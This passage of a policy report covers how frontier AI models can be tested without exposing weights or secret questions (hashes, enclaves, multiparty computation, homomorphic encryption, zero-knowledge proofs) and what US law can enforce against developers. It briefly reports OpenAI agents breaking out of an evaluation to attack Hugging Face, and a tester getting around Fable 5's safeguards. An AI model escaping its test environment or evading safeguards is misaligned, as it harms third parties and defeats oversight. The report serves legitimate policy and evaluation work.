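There are good reasons to leave the choice of technique to agencies and developers. GAO's experts favored technology-neutral rules, which stay relevant as AI changes. They also warned that privacy-enhancing technologies are not always robust. Encryption, for example, doesn't stop someone from inferring private facts from a model's answers. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Comment on “NIST SP 800-226”* that differential privacy's rapid move from theory to practice had exposed many open questions about how to deploy it effectively.

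A company could also satisfy a badly written rule while protecting almost nobody. If the rule required differential privacy without limiting epsilon or setting the unit of privacy, the company could comply with an epsilon of 20 for each sentence of training text. Near and Darais call weak guarantees of this kind "privacy theater". But a strict limit on epsilon would add noise that could make a medical model less accurate, particularly for small groups of patients.

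One argument for requiring PETs is that the office bears the expense and loss of accuracy from protecting privacy, while claimants suffer most of the harm from a leak and usually have no say in the decision. Agencies also may not act if they are only encouraged to. In 2022, officials at 20 of 24 large agencies told GAO that they had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI, and 13 of the 20 blamed a lack of guidance or expertise. An order to use PETs wouldn't fix that on its own, and neither will guidance that doesn't mention them.

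GAO's experts wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law that explicitly covers AI. GAO itself suggested in 2013 that Congress consider strengthening consumer privacy law, but Congress had not acted by March 2026.

Requiring tests for leaks would avoid most of the objections to requiring a particular technique. An agency that trained a model on personal records would have to run extraction and membership tests before releasing it, and publish the results. If the agency claimed differential privacy, it would also have to publish epsilon, delta and the unit of privacy so that outsiders could judge the claim. OMB could impose these requirements on agencies with a memorandum, but extending them to private developers would probably take a law.

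## How a model can be tested without exposing its secrets

A test can expose trade secrets, state secrets and personal data. Developers guard their models' weights and security agencies guard their test questions, but nobody can run the test without bringing the two together.

Testers usually send their questions to the developer's online service, which processes them in plain text. Even if the developer promises not to log the questions, they may accidentally end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Sending the model's weights to the tester would avoid this, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that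 without privacy for evaluators, their independence and results are hard to fully trust.

Order 14409 relies on confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which may deter a leak but can't physically prevent one. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose weights leaked would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

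Technology can do better in some cases. Suppose the NSA has 500 secret questions about breaking into industrial control systems, and a developer has a secret model. They want to learn how many questions the model gets right and nothing else. Five techniques could help:

| Technique | What it hides | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The weights | Whoever checks that the hashed file is the one in use |
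| Secure enclave | The weights and the questions | The chipmaker, the software and the chip's physical security |
| Multiparty computation | The weights and the questions | That the parties running it don't pool their data |
| Homomorphic encryption | The questions, while the weights stay with the developer | That the developer ran the right model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights | The cryptography, and the choice of test |

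### Fixing a model's identity

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing a single weight changes the whole string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. The developer gives the NSA the hash of its weights before the test. At release, an inspector hashes the released model's weights, and if the strings match, the released model is the tested one. Hashing an 800-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes about 13 minutes.

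The NSA can commit to its questions in the same way, so it can later show that it didn't change them after seeing the answers. It should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who guessed the questions could hash the guess and check whether the hashes match.

A hash can't show how much a model has changed. An extra hour of training changes the hash as completely as replacing the model would. Customers of a closed model also never see the model file, so they depend on someone who does to check its hash.

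### Secure enclaves

An enclave lets the weights and the questions meet on a machine that neither side can look into. The test would run like this:

1. One side rents a machine with a suitable chip. The manufacturer has burned secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a signing key, and has published a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads. The software has no remote login and can send out only the agreed result.
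3. The developer and the NSA each send a fresh random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. This step is called remote attestation, and the random number proves that the report isn't an old recording.
4. Each side compares the hashes with those of software it has inspected. If they match, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the NSA sends the encrypted questions.
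5. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down, which destroys its temporary encryption keys.

The code that runs the model may itself be a trade secret, which makes inspection difficult. Trask and colleagues propose that a developer black out parts of the code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions. The approved functions could safely include one that multiplies two matrices, for example, but not one that opens a network connection.

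The two sides still have to trust the chipmaker, whose lowest-level software is secret. They also have to believe that the chipmaker and the cloud company won't work together against them.

Enclaves used to be very slow for this work. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, in an enclave on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without an enclave. If the NSA's questions and answers came to a million tokens, the test would cost $58 and take more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and about 83 minutes on the graphics chip.

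Graphics chips with built-in enclaves have removed most of that penalty. On Nvidia's H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% in the number of tokens processed per second. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses, of 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17.5% for one with 30 billion. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed.)

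Larger models need several chips, which have to encrypt the data they send each other. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and 3% slower on eight. With badly configured software, it ran 30% to 40% slower. Both work at a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not check whether the protection holds.

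A test that takes 10 hours outside an enclave would take about 10.3 hours inside one with a 3% loss of speed, or 12.1 hours with a 17.5% loss. The added computing time is no longer a good reason for a developer to refuse an enclave.

### Computing on split or encrypted numbers

Secure multiparty computation needs no special chip. Suppose one of the model's weights is 7, and part of the NSA's question, converted to a number, is 5. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The developer splits 7 into two random-looking shares, such as 60 and 48, whose sum, 108, leaves a remainder of 7. It keeps one share and gives the NSA the other. The NSA splits its 5 the same way.

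To add secret numbers, each side just adds its shares. To multiply them, the two sides need three helper numbers, a, b and their product c, which a separate procedure has already split between them. Say a is 20 and b is 30, so c is 600, or 95 modulo 101. The two sides jointly reveal 7 − 20 and 5 − 30, which are 88 and 76 modulo 101. Since neither side knows a or b, these reveal nothing about 7 or 5. The product is then:

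95 + (88 × 30) + (76 × 20) + (88 × 76) ≡ 35 (mod 101)

Each side can calculate its share of this sum from its shares of a, b and c, so even the 35 stays secret. They combine their shares only at the end, to reveal the score.

But a model with seven billion parameters performs roughly seven billion multiplications for every token. Software can handle many at once, but the two sides still have to exchange a lot of data, and steps such as finding the largest of several numbers take more messages than addition does. An enclave avoids this traffic because both secrets are on one machine. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that privacy-preserving methods can also efficiently check that a company ran the model it promised rather than a weaker one.

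With homomorphic encryption, the developer runs the model on questions it can't read. A toy version works on single bits. The NSA picks a secret key, say 1,001, and encrypts a 1 by adding a small even number and a multiple of the key:

1 + 6 + (5 × 1,001) = 5,012

The NSA encrypts another 1 as 1 + 4 + (7 × 1,001) = 7,012. The developer multiplies the two encrypted numbers and returns 35,144,144. The NSA divides this by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the answer is 1, as it should be for 1 × 1.

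The small numbers act as noise that hides the bit, and they grow with each multiplication, as the remainders of 7 and 5 became 35 here. If the noise outgrows the key, the answer is wrong, so a long calculation needs repeated, computationally intensive steps to reduce it. Encrypted arithmetic is often thousands of times slower than ordinary arithmetic. Even at a thousandfold slowdown, the 10-hour test would take nearly 14 months on the same hardware. The NSA would also have no proof that the developer had used its best model.

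Practical homomorphic encryption schemes usually rely on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, also use such lattices, and cryptographers examined them publicly for years before NIST approved them. But confidence in those standards doesn't automatically extend to homomorphic encryption, which uses different settings that often leave much more room for noise to grow and can make the underlying problem easier to attack.

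Someone could also store the encrypted questions and decrypt them years later if a better attack appeared, which matters if the questions must stay secret for decades.

### Proving a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a design in which the weights are private, while the test questions and the commitment to the weights are public. The developer runs the test and publishes the score with a proof that anyone can check.

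This only half solves the NSA's problem, because the developer sees the questions. The technique is more useful for public tests, or for secret questions that the NSA is ready to retire.

The proof works because random checks can expose a false calculation with little computation. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. A checker can pick a random list of numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that takes about 300 million multiplications, while redoing the calculation the ordinary way takes a trillion. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong C has at most about a one-in-two-billion chance of passing. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar checks to cryptographic commitments to the matrices, so the checker never sees the matrices themselves.

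These proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. If each of the NSA's 500 questions and its answer fit within 4,096 tokens, proving them all would take about 13 hours and cost $32.

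But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A 500-question test would reach that number after 40 runs.

Anthropic's FlashProve, also from November 2026, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, at 111 tokens a second on one H100. It works on passages of 1,024 tokens, so 500 passages would take about 77 minutes. By default, each proof checks only the next token after the passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for a page of attack code. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. A follow-up, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is designed for the online services through which companies sell their models.

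Some methods need less computation if the developer can reveal a little. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check in which the developer commits to every intermediate result, then opens the values along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking it takes about 12. But the checker also receives the weights on that path, which the developer of a closed model may not accept.

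Exact proofs also require a change to the model. Ordinary models use decimal arithmetic whose rounding varies with the hardware, so Sable and FlashProve apply their proofs to a whole-number version. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test. For Qwen2.5-32B, however, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. Unless the company sells the whole-number version, its proof is about a slightly different model from the one it sells.

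### The pilots

Enclaves have had the most realistic trials. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran one with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test of GPT-2, an old public model that stood in for Anthropic's own, on five rows of a biology dataset. Each side first supplied a fake version of its files so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real ones. Both sides then approved the code and sent their real files to an H100 enclave.

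The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot tested the procedure with a public model and public data, so neither side risked exposing secrets.

Google DeepMind announced a more serious trial on 27 August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The trial ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed but small and fairly old model, in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. The first test used questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. No model had processed these questions before, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, graded the answers. Singapore's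 AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, don't report the scores.

The protection had acknowledged gaps. Some of Google's code stayed secret and was too hard to replace with open code, so the testers couldn't confirm that all of it was safe. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also ran the cloud and signed the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, but in this test that company was also the developer being tested. A government tester should insist on a different cloud provider, or at least have someone other than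 the developer verify the report.

Other projects have applied related methods to data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how outsiders examined a private training dataset held by the research group EleutherAI. In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service for testing medical models on patient records without exposing the records or the models' code, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*.

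### What the techniques can't fix

Even perfect proof that a test was run correctly is of little use if the test is bad. If the 500 questions are too easy, an enclave that works correctly will still produce a misleading score.

Researchers have also broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behavior, interfere with it while it runs, or give it false information about where data sits in memory. Chipmakers can fix such flaws, and testers can refuse to use outdated versions, but nobody can recall weights that have already leaked. Running the test on enclaves from two manufacturers would make the score harder to fake, because an attacker would have to break both, but it would also make a leak more likely, because breaking either one would expose the secrets.

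The machine's location matters for the same reason. The NSA might reasonably refuse to send classified questions to a commercial data center. It could put the enclave in its own building, but then it would have unlimited physical access to a chip holding the developer's weights, which is when attacks are easiest.

Red-teaming is harder to protect than a fixed list of questions because each attempt depends on the last reply. If the developer and the testers both had to approve every step, and each approval took 27 minutes as in the 2024 pilot, 50 attempts would take more than 22 hours. They could approve a chat program once and let the testers use it freely, but then the developer couldn't see what the testers were extracting from the model. The developer would also need to know which attack worked in order to fix a flaw, so the two sides should agree beforehand on which transcripts the testers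 will hand over.

A realistic test of an agent may also need internet access, which the enclave is designed to block. Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could help contain a dangerous agent, since the machine would halt if the model tampered with its own software and the hashes stopped matching. This is speculative because, by their own description, the chip measures the software as it loads, so catching later tampering would need continuous checks.

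### What government rules say

Order 14409 doesn't require any of these techniques, but its call for "appropriate" protections leaves agencies free to use them, including enclaves. The British government's published examples of ways to check AI systems include *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, which is about OpenMined's software. The listing doesn't oblige anyone to use the software or accept its results.

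Officials could start with hashes, which need no new hardware and reveal nothing useful about the weights. Under the framework, the government could ask each developer for hashes of the model it submits and the model it releases. If the two differed, the developer would have to explain the change, and the government could decide whether to test again. For closed models, Schnabl and colleagues describe how an enclave could check the hash each time the model starts and give customers a signed statement that they are using the version that passed.

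## What can be enforced against developers

A developer might refuse to run a test, to report the results, or to hold back a model while officials examine it. Congress has passed no law that makes any of these refusals illegal in itself. The consequences depend on whether officials can find an older law that fits, and on what the developer wants from the government. In early December 2026 the main formal consequences are:

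| Source of power | If it won't test | If it won't report | If it won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | None | A fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | None |
| Order 14409 | None | None | None |
| Export controls | None | None | A license requirement that can take the model offline |
| California's frontier AI law | A penalty, if the company's own published plan promised the test | Up to $1 million per violation | A penalty, if its own plan promised a delay |

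Courts can overturn a presidential order that has no legal basis. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power, and the owners got their mills back.

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, 2024) reviewed 15 existing powers that might support federal control of frontier models. They rated the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law as the most promising, but concluded that a full system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation.

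### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary to enforce or administer the Act. The Commerce Department exercises this power for him, mostly by surveying industries that matter to defense. Before Biden's order, it had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The maximum fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so the threat of prison would have to be the main deterrent.

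Critics argued that Biden had stretched the Act too far. At a U.S. House hearing, a member from South Carolina asked what test results had to do with defense production. The member added that the country was not at war and that AI is not a temporary emergency, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". The attorneys general of 20 states also objected. Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, testified that Biden would have been on solid legal ground if he had dealt only with the government's own use of AI. Other opponents argued that the Act is about production, not restriction.

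Bullock and colleagues called the public arguments about restriction and about the lack of a national emergency "legally dubious". Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defense, which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the Act in peacetime, for example to keep natural gas flowing to California during its 2000–2001 electricity crisis. The Center for American Progress has also listed the Act among the powers a president could use to deal with AI.

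The reporting duty restricted nothing, so the complaint about restriction is wrong. A better objection is that a permanent quarterly duty goes well beyond a survey, and that Commerce would have needed to tie each of its open-ended questions to the Act's purposes. Since June 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A court would probably have upheld the single survey of January 2024, but it might have cut back the rule proposed in September 2024. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

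Even on its broadest reading, section 705 only lets officials obtain information, so they could not use it to make a company run a test or delay a launch.

Title I of the Act is more forceful, since it lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts. In theory, an agency could use it to make a developer accept a testing contract, though that would be a new use of the power and would likely lead to litigation. A House bill to renew the Act would make this harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

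The Act is also temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

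The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the few sections of the Act that never expire, and section 705 is not among them. So on 5 December, the power Biden used to require reports from developers had six days left unless Congress renewed it again. The House bill would extend it to September 2031. A committee approved that bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

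### Emergency powers and cloud customers

Biden used a different law for section 4.2(c) of his order, which covers cloud companies' foreign customers. That section relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which earlier presidents had also used against malicious cyber activity (Mondaq, 2023).

IEEPA lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat control transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This fits a Chinese laboratory renting servers in Virginia well, but not an American company that trains a model in Texas and sells it to Americans, because that sale has no foreign party. A willful violation carries up to $1 million in fines and 20 years in prison, much heavier penalties than under the Defense Production Act.

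Congress has also barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that a model and its outputs arguably fall under that exception. So IEEPA can help officials find out who rents American computing power, but it is a weak legal basis for testing American models.

### What it costs to decline a voluntary review

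Order 14409 does not authorize licensing or penalize a developer that declines to participate, and under section 5(c) it creates no enforceable rights. But lawyers who advise developers don't assume that a developer can decline without consequences.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that don't participate may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, federal cybersecurity help or a place among the trusted partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order doesn't specify consequences, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. A developer with large federal sales has a lot to lose, but a startup that sells only to private customers has almost nothing to lose.

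Industry regulators mostly supervise the companies that use AI. A banking regulator could ask a bank whether the government had reviewed the model the bank uses, and the bank would probably pass the question on to the developer.

The Federal Trade Commission can act directly against developers that deceive consumers. It could not punish a company for skipping a test, but it could bring a case against one for advertising an audit that never took place. This gives the voluntary September accord slightly more force, at least over what signatories tell the public about their compliance.

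Lawsuits and insurance could add pressure on developers to participate in voluntary testing. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary framework with many participants may become a standard of care, which is the level of caution a court expects from a responsible company. If a hospital sued a developer after an attack, the hospital's lawyers could tell the jury that every major competitor had submitted its models for review and this developer had not. An insurer that expected such lawsuits might charge the developer more.

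The administration's secrecy weakens this kind of pressure, however. A jury would struggle to apply an unpublished standard, and the developer could argue that it had no way to know its model exceeded a secret threshold.

Criminal law does even less to encourage testing. Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates no new crimes. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without authorization, and the Supreme Court read it narrowly in 2021. Ropes & Gray nevertheless advises companies to check what their AI agents can reach, because prosecutors might argue that an agent exceeded its authorized access. If agents escaped from a test as OpenAI's did in July, prosecutors would have to show that a person intended the break-in, not merely that someone tested too little.

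These pressures are modest, and a determined company could tolerate most of them. It would have more trouble ignoring an official who can take its product off the market.

### The export-control letter

In June 2026, according to former White House AI adviser David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix a problem with the safeguards on its Fable 5 model or withdraw the model, and Anthropic declined. Sacks said a trusted partner of the company and the government had found a way around the safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic says the tester found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

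Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

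Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control chip sales to China. A willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the company could not realistically ignore the letter.

It isn't clear that the letter was lawful. A user who queries Fable 5 gets an answer but not the model's weights, which stay on the servers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and the bureau wrote in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered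 such access. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, without access to the weights. The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the export rules for software don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert could work backward from it to the source code. Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic. He considers the legal framework at least plausible and suggests that some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That theory would support a limit on those outputs more easily than a ban on all foreign users.

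Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the dispute between Anthropic and the government ended before a court could settle the question. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* reports the terms Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave when he lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organizations. A regulator might impose duties like these, but no published rule contained them.

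The letter also put pressure on other developers. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had taken note of the letter when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and that the system is voluntary in name only. The claim that the system is voluntary in name only seems right for the largest developers, whose revenue depends on selling access online, but is less convincing for developers of open models, because a letter can't undo the release of their files. The R Street Institute objects more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints.

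Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government may need to block some models, but calls this approach the worst version of a licensing regime. Officials acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The threat of a shutdown could also damage existing testing. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with the government's testing center if their disclosures can lead to one.

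As a remedy, it proposes requiring officials to put their evidence in writing and send it to Congress within 48 hours, and letting an emergency order expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. The government could still act quickly under these limits. They might not have shortened the Fable shutdown, which lasted only 19 days, but Anthropic would have had a written finding to contest.

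### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's other dispute with the government was about how the military could use Claude, not about testing. The company's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept a contract term that allowed all lawful uses, and the company refused on the 26th.

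On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The government had never before applied that designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The department relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic (2026) challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation.

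On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering a further appeal.

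The Washington ruling could matter for testing because the majority relied on what a supplier might later do to its product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the decision widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The department might apply similar reasoning to a developer that refused to let it inspect a model, since it would know even less about how that model could change. No court has considered such a case.

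A designation under the statute the appeals court considered bars a company from the department's supply chain, but the company can still sell to a bank or to the public. The California ruling gives developers some protection against retaliation by officials. For example, a company that publicly criticized a government test and then lost its defense work could argue that the department was punishing its speech.

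### How long federal pressure can last

If a new president revoked Order 14409, the government could still make the threats that back it, because they rest on export and procurement laws that only Congress can repeal. A future administration with different priorities could use the same kind of letter against a different company.

Companies have some protection when an agency treats voluntary guidance as binding, because the agency has skipped the public comment normally required for a regulation. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the appeals court in Washington threw out guidance on air pollution monitoring because the Environmental Protection Agency was treating it as mandatory. If officials refused to deal with any developer that ignored the AI framework, a developer could bring a similar case. Section 5(c) wouldn't prevent that, because it only means the order itself creates no rights.

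A legal challenge would be difficult to win. The duty to publish drafts has an exception for military and foreign affairs functions, which the NSA would probably invoke. Congress also exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the usual procedures and from ordinary court review, so a company that receives a letter like Anthropic's has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. If officials make their requests by phone under a framework that outsiders can't read, a company may also struggle to prove that it faced a requirement.

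### State laws and the California lawsuit

States have gone further than the federal government in attaching penalties to safety promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, summarize the results when they release a model, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

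The Act doesn't prescribe any particular test, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own plan. If a developer writes that it will test whether every model can help with biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date, it breaks the law, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

The Act also requires regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Order 14409 does not address these risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar purpose and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

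On 16 November 2026, California also sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which resulted from a test that went wrong. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation, so the case could help establish how carefully a developer must isolate its own tests. The state may cite the incident-response practices that NIST and CISA published in October as a description of reasonable care. OpenAI could answer that the practices were published three months after the attack. A ruling for California would still give developers a financial reason to follow such practices, which no federal agency has given them.

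The Trump administration wants to replace state AI rules with a single national standard. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to set the national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them. If Congress overrode them without requiring tests or disclosures of its own, developers would no longer face the clearest penalties for breaking a safety promise.

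### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. The regulator could evaluate a model and block it, but developers would have no fixed federal standard to meet beforehand.
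- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer that refused a test would presumably get no approval, so officials would not have to find a danger first.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

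Schiff's MONITOR Act would do the most to change what happens to a developer that won't wait to release a model. Today the government has to find a law that lets it stop a release. Under the bill, the developer would need permission first. A developer would then gain nothing by refusing to wait, but the regulator's speed and fairness would matter much more, since a slow office could delay a harmless model as easily as a dangerous one.

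The SAFE AI Act would address problems that a review just before release can't. Evaluators inside a company could see a model while staff were still training it or using it internally. Liability would also cover a case like the attack on Hugging Face, even without proof that anyone intended it. But most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after signing. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, by which time developers would probably have released several more generations of models.

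A law would largely settle whether the executive branch has the authority to require tests. Developers could still argue, particularly against the MONITOR Act, that requiring approval before release unconstitutionally restricts speech. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. All three proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which conflicts with the single national standard his White House has asked for.

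## Testing rules for the AI that government buys and uses

The president doesn't need a new law to set testing rules for the AI that federal agencies use themselves. OMB can bind the agencies with a memorandum, and an agency can write testing terms into its contracts. These requirements apply far more to ordinary systems, such as a program that screens benefit claims, than to frontier models.

### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's

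OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March 2024. According to the law firm Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agencies had to appoint a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of their AI uses, and identify which uses affected people's safety or rights. They had to follow minimum practices for those uses.

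On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB kept the chief AI officers, the inventories and many of the minimum practices, but merged the safety and rights categories into a single "high-impact" category. It also told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles and to buy American AI where possible. The Federation of American Scientists considers the new approach more flexible and says it leaves more to each agency.

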